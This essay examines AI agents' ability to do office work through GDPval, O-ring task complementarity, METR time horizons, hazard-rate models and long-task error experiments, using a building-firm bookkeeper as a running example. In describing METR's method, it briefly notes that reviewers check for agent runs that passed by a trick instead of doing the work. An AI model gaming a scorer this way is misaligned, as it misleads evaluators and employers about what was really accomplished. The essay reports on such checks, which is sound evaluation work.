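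The price advantage has probably shrunk as well. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculates that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Prices per token (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) kept dropping, but token use by newer models that reason at length grew faster than prices fell. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis reports that the model averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the mix of tasks in its main index. Those aren't GDPval tasks, but if a GDPval task cost as much, the professional would still be about 14 times more expensive than the AI, rather than 474 times, and the review would cost over three times as much as the AI.

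### What a task list leaves out

GDPval's requests are much clearer than many real ones. Each includes the full context up front, and the model completes the task without clarifying questions or feedback. Reviewers rated 89% of the requests as well specified by the standards of their occupation, so professionals do receive requests like these. The benchmark excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people.

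Patwardhan and colleagues tested vaguer requests by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models are presumably better at this, but the experiment suggests that a high GDPval score partly reflects the work of the person who wrote the request. At the building firm, the owner is more likely to ask "can you sort out the Henderson job?", and working out what that means may be the hardest part.

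Task lists also don't fully capture the work of deciding what to do next. O*NET's broad activities include organising, planning and prioritising work, and communicating with colleagues, but exposure scores use its task statements, which describe work someone has already decided to do. On the last day of the quarter, the bookkeeper may leave a small mismatch for next week and spend the morning chasing a missing £40,000 invoice. A test that presents one task at a time doesn't measure the ability to make that decision.

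Benchmark tasks also leave out handovers between people, for a similar reason. The bookkeeper gets receipts from site managers and passes figures to an accountant who likes them in a particular layout. A benchmark task starts when all the files have arrived and ends when the product is finished, so it doesn't include chasing missing receipts.

The tasks in a job also depend on one another. If the bookkeeper records a deposit on a digger as a cost, the tax estimate will be wrong, but GDPval would mark the two tasks separately and give full credit for the second. Some newer tests connect the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) has added AA-Briefcase, which is built from projects lasting several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Another test, by the research group Epoch AI, uses real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real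 work?* that none of six leading models met the standard the group expects of an employee.

GDPval is also a small sample. The 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks for their occupations, or 14%. With five tasks per occupation, each task is a fifth of an occupation's score, so a high overall average could hide a duty that AI can't do at all.

### Nineteen tasks out of twenty

Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks. A person succeeds at each 95% of the time. An AI always succeeds at 19 and always fails at the twentieth. On a benchmark that tests every task equally often, both score 95%.

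If the job is finished only when all 20 tasks succeed, and mistakes on different tasks are unrelated, the person finishes it 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. The AI never finishes it because it always fails the same task, and a second copy of the AI would fail that task too. Adding a second person would help, since the two people would tend to make different mistakes.

The 36% figure understates how often the person would finish, because people notice some of their own mistakes. A person who caught and fixed half of them would finish about 60% of the time. But the AI would still never finish, and its average score would not show this.

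Real models are uneven in a somewhat similar way, though less extremely. In OpenAI's April figures, GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on a test of customer service for a telecoms company and 88.5% on OpenAI's own investment-banking tasks, but 60.0% on another finance test and 54.1% on a test of office questions. These scores differ partly because some tests are harder than others. In the 2025 GDPval results, where every model did the same tasks, the best models came close to the experts in government and retail, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors.

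If the employer reorganises the job so that the AI does its 19 tasks and a person does the twentieth, the pair succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 36% for the person alone. The person also has only one task to do instead of 20. On these numbers the AI is very valuable, even though it could not do the whole job by itself.

The result depends on how well the AI and the person pass work back and forth. If each handover goes right 95% of the time, and the job needs one handover to the person and one back, the pair still succeeds about 86% of the time. But suppose the awkward task is deciding whether an odd invoice is genuine, and it comes up ten times in the job. A person working alone then has 29 steps to get right and finishes about 23% of the time. The pair has ten human steps and 20 handovers, and the handovers bring its success rate down to about 21%, even though the AI is as good as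 before.

The employer also has to know which task the AI fails at. The firm will find out within a week if the failure is visible, but if the AI produces a plausible answer every time, the firm may not notice until the tax office finds an error.

### Jobs as chains of tasks

Economists call tasks complements when doing one of them well is worth more if the others are also done well. Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its simplest form, the value of the output is proportional to

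q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. If any q is zero, so is the output, which is what happens to the AI in the example with 20 tasks.

An exposure score adds tasks, whereas Kremer's model multiplies them. Adding works well when the tasks are separate. If a clerk spends the morning translating letters and the afternoon entering data, an AI that takes over the translation saves half the clerk's time however the data entry goes. Multiplying is more accurate for the building firm's accounts, which are of little use if the bank balance is wrong. Most jobs presumably include both kinds of task, and O*NET doesn't record which tasks depend on which.

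Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the idea to AI in a 2026 paper, *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker whose employer automates some tasks has more time for the rest and does them better. That better work is worth more when the machines do their own part well, so the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure scores that simply add up tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces. In the model, automating one task also affects the gain from automating others, so a firm may automate nothing for some time and then automate a whole group of tasks at once.

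The usual reply to arguments from bottlenecks is that firms redesign jobs. An employer with a cheap and excellent way of doing 19 of a job's 20 tasks has a strong reason to separate the twentieth. OpenAI's communications team has done this on a small scale. It used GPT-5.5 to help build a system that scores the risk of requests for staff to speak at events. Software now handles the low-risk requests, and people still review the others.

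The reply is good, but it weakens the description of AI as a coworker. Altman's median human could join a company and do whatever a remote colleague does without the company reorganizing first. If a firm has to rebuild its jobs before AI is useful, AI is arriving more like electricity than like a new colleague. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity took decades to spread through the economy, partly because firms had to change their procedures to use it.

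Some tasks are also hard to separate from the rest of the job. The building firm could have an AI keep the books and a person answer for them only when the tax office writes. But that person would first have to make sense of a quarter's worth of entries, which the bookkeeper already understood from having made them.

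## Reading a time-horizon figure

An exposure score shows how many of a job's tasks an AI could do, but not how long or involved those tasks are. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time.

The time-horizon figure has been influential, but it is easy to misread. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, note that the New York Times has likened METR's chart of horizons to Moore's law, and that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include Senator Bernie Sanders.

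### From test runs to a horizon

One of the shortest tasks in METR's suite, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimate that a task has to take around an hour before it could be a paid project on its own.

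The human times come from baseliners, the people METR timed on the tasks, or from estimates where nobody finished. METR first tries a model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes any faults unrelated to its ability. It then runs the model six times independently on every task in the main suite, for a total of well over 1,000 runs. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by a trick instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

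A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how fast a piece of code runs. For those, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance, such as the average human score on RE-Bench. An agent that falls just short of the pass mark gets no credit.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1 and S is one half, whatever the value of β. A computer finds the h and β that best match the agent's results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

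An agent with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.86 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, or about 96 minutes. That ratio is typical of the models in the original paper.

| Human time (t) | t/h | (t/h)^0.86 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.125 | 0.17 | 86% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 40 hours | 5 | 3.99 | 20% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, and each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent with a horizon of a full working day would therefore still fail about one in seven of the tasks that take a person an hour, and would complete one in five of the tasks that take a person a week.

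The formula describes this decline but doesn't explain it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical problems and also tried a curve in which success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order. The paper treats horizons as summaries of performance on a particular benchmark, not as fixed properties of the model, because they depend on the choice of tasks and human baseline.

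### From one hour to 27 hours

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its results in March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

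By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from March 2025, as they had originally, the longest would have been only about seven hours.

The change of tasks complicates this comparison. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January revision, reports that the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. Some of the apparent acceleration came from older models doing worse on the new tasks. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

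Progress has still been fast enough to make forecasters doubt their predictions. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is only slightly above her original guess, although it was measured on different tasks.

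In the original paper, METR's researchers extrapolated the trend and expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length around September 2027. It is unclear what this would mean for an employer. In METR's post on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors notes that most human projects lasting months involve collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might need a manager's regular feedback to finish a three-year project, or it might need none, and METR's self-contained tasks can't distinguish between these cases.

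### Common misreadings

A 27-hour time horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Many people misread it as the length of time the agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A 27-hour task might therefore take the agent only a few hours.

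Readers also make the reverse mistake of treating a long running time as a long time horizon. An agent that spends a whole weekend sorting receipts has shown that it doesn't need sleep, which is one meaning of "tireless", but it hasn't shown a 48-hour horizon.

Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. Similarly, if the bookkeeper at the building firm has to check 500 unrelated invoices at five minutes each, the work takes more than a week, but it is still a five-minute task done 500 times. A better example of a long task is finding out why the year's accounts don't balance, when each correction exposes another discrepancy and the bookkeeper has to remember what they have already tried. METR's example is debugging a complex system.

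The 50% is an average across tasks of a given length, and a third misreading treats it as the chance of success on each task. METR looked at older data for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AIs. An AI's runs on a given task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if separate runs were independent.

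This affects how much retrying helps. Suppose an employer can recognise a good result and gives the agent two attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would complete 75% of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, it would complete about 58%. Switching to another model may not help much either, because Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

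The pattern is less discouraging for an employer who sees the same kinds of task every week. After a few weeks, the employer may know which kinds the agent always gets right and assign it only those. The agent would then be much more dependable on that work than its 50% rate suggests, but someone else would have to do the rest.

An agent with twice the time horizon does not necessarily need half the supervision, according to METR's post on the method's limits. It may need human help half as often, but its mistakes on longer work will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

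### Work without an answer key

A program can check the answers to METR's horizon tasks, and much of the training that has made AI better also relies on answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works especially well in programming and mathematics, where scoring is quick and automatic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

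AI companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so a benchmark like METR's will tend to overstate those models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the training tasks. METR acknowledges in its post that this is hard to achieve.

To look for this effect, METR researchers rated the longer tasks in the original paper on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they were improving at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. In failed runs, the researchers saw agents struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

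A time horizon also depends on how the work is scored. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic scorer does. In the bookkeeper's case, a program can check that a spreadsheet's total matches the bank balance, but the accountant also needs to follow how the bookkeeper reached it, and might reject a correct spreadsheet full of unexplained adjustments. A horizon measured with automatic scoring therefore leaves out much of what a colleague would want from the same work.

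METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

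By September, time-horizon tasks were only a small part of how METR assessed a new model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests included a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task in which the model wrote a report on an open-ended research question.

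The November update found a similar contrast. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. That is a higher standard than matching the median worker. Models did worse where good work is a matter of judgement. METR found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments.

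Models are improving at this work too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Their rate of improvement is hard to establish, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects it to stay that way. Measuring a time horizon requires many tasks with agreed passes and fails, but two competent readers may mark the same philosophical argument differently.

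The gap may also be visible in office work. In a post two days before METR's update, OpenAI said that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Its agents succeeded on 46% of unaided tasks of about three hours. On the curve used above, that rate corresponds to a horizon of about two and a half hours, whereas an agent with a 27-hour horizon should succeed on 87% of such tasks.

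There are several reasons to expect an agent in an office to do worse than its published time horizon suggests. Employees' tasks may need context that an outsider lacks, and a busy researcher may hand over the tedious or awkward jobs first. An employee is also likely to judge the result more broadly than METR's scorers do. None of these reasons implies that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### Different horizons for different work

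METR's main suite consists of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In a 2025 study, METR applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software. For visual computer use, where an agent has to read a screen and click in the right place, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual perception was poor.

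At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to a horizon of only 16 to 40 minutes on tasks done through a screen. The comparison covers models from 2025, however, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. An agent doing the bookkeeper's work may reconcile the firm's accounts quickly if it can reach them through code, but it could struggle if an old accounting package forces it to navigate menus. In a more extreme example, the METR post puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

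A time horizon may not mean much for some kinds of work. The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This holds well across METR's original suite, where human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the link is weak in METR's own attempt to measure horizons on video understanding and in a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI also found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming task and a model's success on it, although price ought to be a reasonable guide to the hours involved. According to the METR post, its author still doesn't know why.

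METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. An office job usually mixes several kinds of work, so an employer can't apply a horizon measured on software tasks to the whole job. A bookkeeper might work on spreadsheets, make phone calls and read photographed receipts in the same day, and an agent could have a different horizon for each.

### How precise the figures are

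In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The METR author writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little sense in caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

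The January suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between about 3 and 12 hours. But the new tasks soon became too easy as well. Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which ranges from less than one working day to more than eight. When a model passes nearly every task, the few it fails largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using.

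The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculated that allowing for uncertainty in the human times across the whole suite widens the confidence intervals by a further 14%.

The November tasks extend the range, but measuring how long people take on tasks of that length is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that even 50 new tasks would need 3,200 hours of human work, which could easily cost over $1 million. In 2024, many academics were shocked that a benchmark of difficult science questions had cost about a tenth as much.

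Another limit is that tasks that take humans longer aren't always much harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks based on which AIs had solved it, then compared it with human time by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical 3-minute one.

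A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. Today's best models passed that stretch long ago, and the relationship is close to linear over the rest of the range.

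The line relating task length to difficulty for AI may not stay straight. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line as shorter ones, and think there could be further flat or steep stretches. If tasks of 30 to 100 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could raise horizons sharply. On a steep stretch, where difficulty rises quickly with length, real progress would raise horizons so little that it would look like a stall.

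### Why the trend is more secure

METR's post on the limits still defends the main result. Its author considers the growth rate more important than any one model's horizon, and thinks the paper estimated that rate well. Horizons have grown so much since 2019 that errors in individual figures hardly change the estimated rate. For example, it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the latest models' horizons are measured in hours.

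Errors that affect every model equally also have little effect on the trend, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed for errors in the human completion times. The same would be true if METR's tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI.

Besides estimating horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI a unitless ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them on METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's own. The chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability on these tasks has grown, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

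The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run growth. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author, has pointed out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration if its estimates of human time for the long tasks are consistently too high or too low. That error would mainly affect the newest models and so distort the end of the trend. If the 27-hour figure should be 13.5 hours, the average doubling time since March 2025 would be about 5.3 months instead of 4.2, which is still shorter than the seven months METR first reported.

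## Testing whether AI stays accurate over long tasks

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, which seems to conflict with calling them tireless. The two seem to conflict partly because "tireless" can describe three different abilities: running without rest, maintaining quality, and finishing a long task correctly. An agent could run for a month without getting worse, yet almost never finish a month's work without a serious mistake.

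AI agents are clearly better than people at running without rest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) mentions the ability to work for longer as one way they differ from people. Agents do sometimes stop too soon, and Anthropic's customer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on what to do when the model ends its turn before the work is done. But software can restart an agent that has stopped, while a wrong figure in the accounts may go unnoticed for months.

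### How small errors add up

Suppose that closing the building firm's quarterly accounts takes 100 steps, each building on the one before, and that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the accounts, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The agent is as reliable on the last step as on the first, but it usually gets the accounts wrong because it has 100 chances to make a mistake.

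Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this argument into a formula. If p is the agent's accuracy at each step, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. With 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and with 99.9%, 693. The rise from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the agent can do, though it looks trivial on a benchmark that tests one step at a time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. This arithmetic makes agents fail at long tasks, and it also helps explain how METR's time horizons could grow so quickly.

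Pessimists have used the argument too. Sinha and colleagues took similar assumptions from a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and LeCun treated each piece as another chance to go wrong. The weak point is the assumption that one error is fatal, since both people and agents can notice and fix mistakes.

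If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This helps as much as cutting the error rate at every step to a tenth. The bank statement helps the bookkeeper catch many errors, because a wrong amount usually keeps the totals from matching.

An agent can recover from an error only if a check reveals it. Suppose ten of the 100 steps have no such check, perhaps because they involve figures a subcontractor gave over the phone. The success rate then falls to about 83%, and those ten steps cause more failures than the other 90 combined. An employer deciding whether to trust an agent with the quarterly accounts would learn more from finding these steps than from measuring the agent's average accuracy.

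### Failure at a constant rate

Most tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) uses time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He borrows the hazard rate from survival analysis, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. He hypothesizes that an agent's hazard rate is constant when time is measured by how long a skilled person would need, as in METR's time horizons, rather than by how long the agent runs.

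With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

For a task twice as long, the chance of success is e^(−2λt), which is S(t) squared. So if an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, it should complete 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

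The length at which success falls to 50% is the agent's half-life, h, as with a radioactive substance. Setting S(t) equal to any success rate p and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the half-life, which is the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two.

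Taken literally, "tireless" would mean that an agent has a constant hazard rate, so after 40 hours without a mistake it is no more likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start. Its chance of completing a task would still fall as tasks get longer. With a half-life of 27 hours, METR's highest published horizon in November 2026, it would complete only 36% of tasks that take a person 40 hours and 1.4% of those that take a working month of 167 hours.

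These last figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR's fitted curve, with the typical slope used earlier, gives 42% for the 40-hour tasks, which is fairly close, but 17% for the month-long ones, which is about 12 times as high. Both curves are constructed to pass through 50% at 27 hours, so an employer can't use the measured horizon to decide which one to trust for a month's work.

### How people's success falls with length

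METR's human baseliners also fail more often on longer tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict. Ord estimates from METR's chart that people succeed on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard rate, they would then complete 25% of three-hour tasks and only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of tasks at the long end of that range.

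Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at noticing that an approach has failed and trying another. He thinks this would be an important weakness in current AI if further research confirmed it. But he says the pattern in METR's chart could also arise because the chart combines people of different abilities.

Suppose half the baseliners have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half, who know the field better, have a half-life of ten hours. At 1.5 hours, the weaker group succeeds 12.5% of the time and the stronger group 90%, for an average of 51%. At 12 hours, the weaker group almost never succeeds and the stronger group succeeds 44% of the time, for an average of 22%. These made-up groups roughly reproduce the human results, even though nobody's risk of failing at any given moment falls as the task goes on.

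METR's pay scheme gave some of its human baseliners a reason to abandon hard tasks, so the curve of their success rate against task length partly reflects when they chose to stop. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, also titled *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, measures AI against the same human results and finds that AI's time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Paying the baseliners better could change their curve considerably, so it is weak evidence either that people have more stamina than agents or that agents have caught up.

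### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, gave up his constant-hazard hypothesis. He credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's results. One way to write it is

S(t) = ½^((t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested, with many close to 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind because every AI model deviated from his original model in the same direction. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

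The table shows what these values would mean for three workers who each complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

| Hazard rate | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 92% | 50% | 3% |
| Falling (k = 0.6, typical of agents) | 82% | 50% | 16% |
| Falling faster (k = 0.37, people) | 73% | 50% | 28% |

A lower k improves the chances of success on very long tasks but makes short tasks less reliable, so neither a lower nor a higher k is better for every employer. It also makes very high success rates harder to predict. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull's horizon for 99% success is only a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

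The explanation that applied to people of different abilities also applies to tasks of different difficulty. At short lengths, an agent completes most of the easy tasks and some of the hard ones. At long lengths, nearly all its successes are on the easy tasks, so the success rate falls more slowly. An observer who sees only the overall curve could mistake this for a hazard rate that falls within each task. If the hazard rate did fall within each task, an agent would become safer to leave alone the longer it had worked without a mistake, which would support describing AI as tireless.

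In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Zhao proves mathematically that METR's curves can't show whether an AI's hazard rate rises during a task. Whenever β, the slope in METR's formula, is 1 or less, as it is for many models, a mixture of tasks with constant but different hazard rates can produce exactly the same curve as a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rate rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the curves are identical.

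Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had convinced Ord. Ord had noted in a footnote to his 2025 essay that varying difficulty might have this effect. None of this proves that hazard rates are constant or rising, but Hamilton's values are what one would expect whether or not agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

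If an agent's repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result, then tasks differ a lot in how hard they are for it, and those differences can account for more of the curve's shape. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard rate. For all five of the most capable models in METR's older data, the main analysis suggested a rising rate. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer data. When the analysis included only tasks with measured human times, none of ten leading models clearly showed a rise.

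Even these results assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't test. The longer task might be harder from the start. For example, a bookkeeper checking January as part of a full year's accounts has more files to search through than one checking only January. To find out whether this matters for AI, researchers would have to give it the same first steps in a short task and in a long one.

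### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao ran this test with chains of simple arithmetic. The model gets a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry from one list and adds the next entry from the other. The numbers stay between 0 and 9, so every step is easy. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem are identical to the 24-step version.

The first experiment tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, on 100 problems, each with a 24-step and a 48-step version. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the same task continued to step 48. Three further experiments on new problems showed the same effect. In one, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps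 of a 96-step problem than on the 48-step version.

The obvious interpretation is that the models worked less carefully because they had more to do, but most of the effect probably has another cause. A longer problem also comes with longer lists. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results, its accuracy was already much lower than with short lists. Asking for all 48 results made little further difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the total effect, but asking for more steps also clearly reduced accuracy. (The requests for fewer results included an extra sentence, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

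The longer lists added 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, a tiny amount for a model that can read whole documents. The right entry may be harder to find in a longer list, or the model's longer reasoning may have given it more chances to make a mistake. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

An AI may make fewer errors on a long task if the task is split up and each part starts from a correct value. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to about that of a short task. For the building firm, this would mean checking the January balance before letting an agent start on February with only the files it needs. The firm would need a reliable way to tell whether the January balance is right.

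These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, not agents doing office work, and the leading models of 2026 are much stronger. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would do. But the simple chain argument assumes that a model that does a step well by itself will also do it well inside a longer task, and the experiments show that this isn't guaranteed.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

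Sinha and colleagues found a different way for accuracy to fall during a task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total meant the model had failed to carry out simple instructions.

Almost every model got the first step right. But for Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, the chance of having made no mistakes fell to 50% in fewer than 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. The model's accuracy at each turn fell as the task went on.

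To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, some of them wrong. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the conversation record contained more errors. A likely reason is that training teaches language models to continue a text in the same pattern, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got worse after a flawed record, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean one.

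This would be a serious problem for the idea of a tireless worker, because one early error would make every later one more likely. But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't lower their accuracy.

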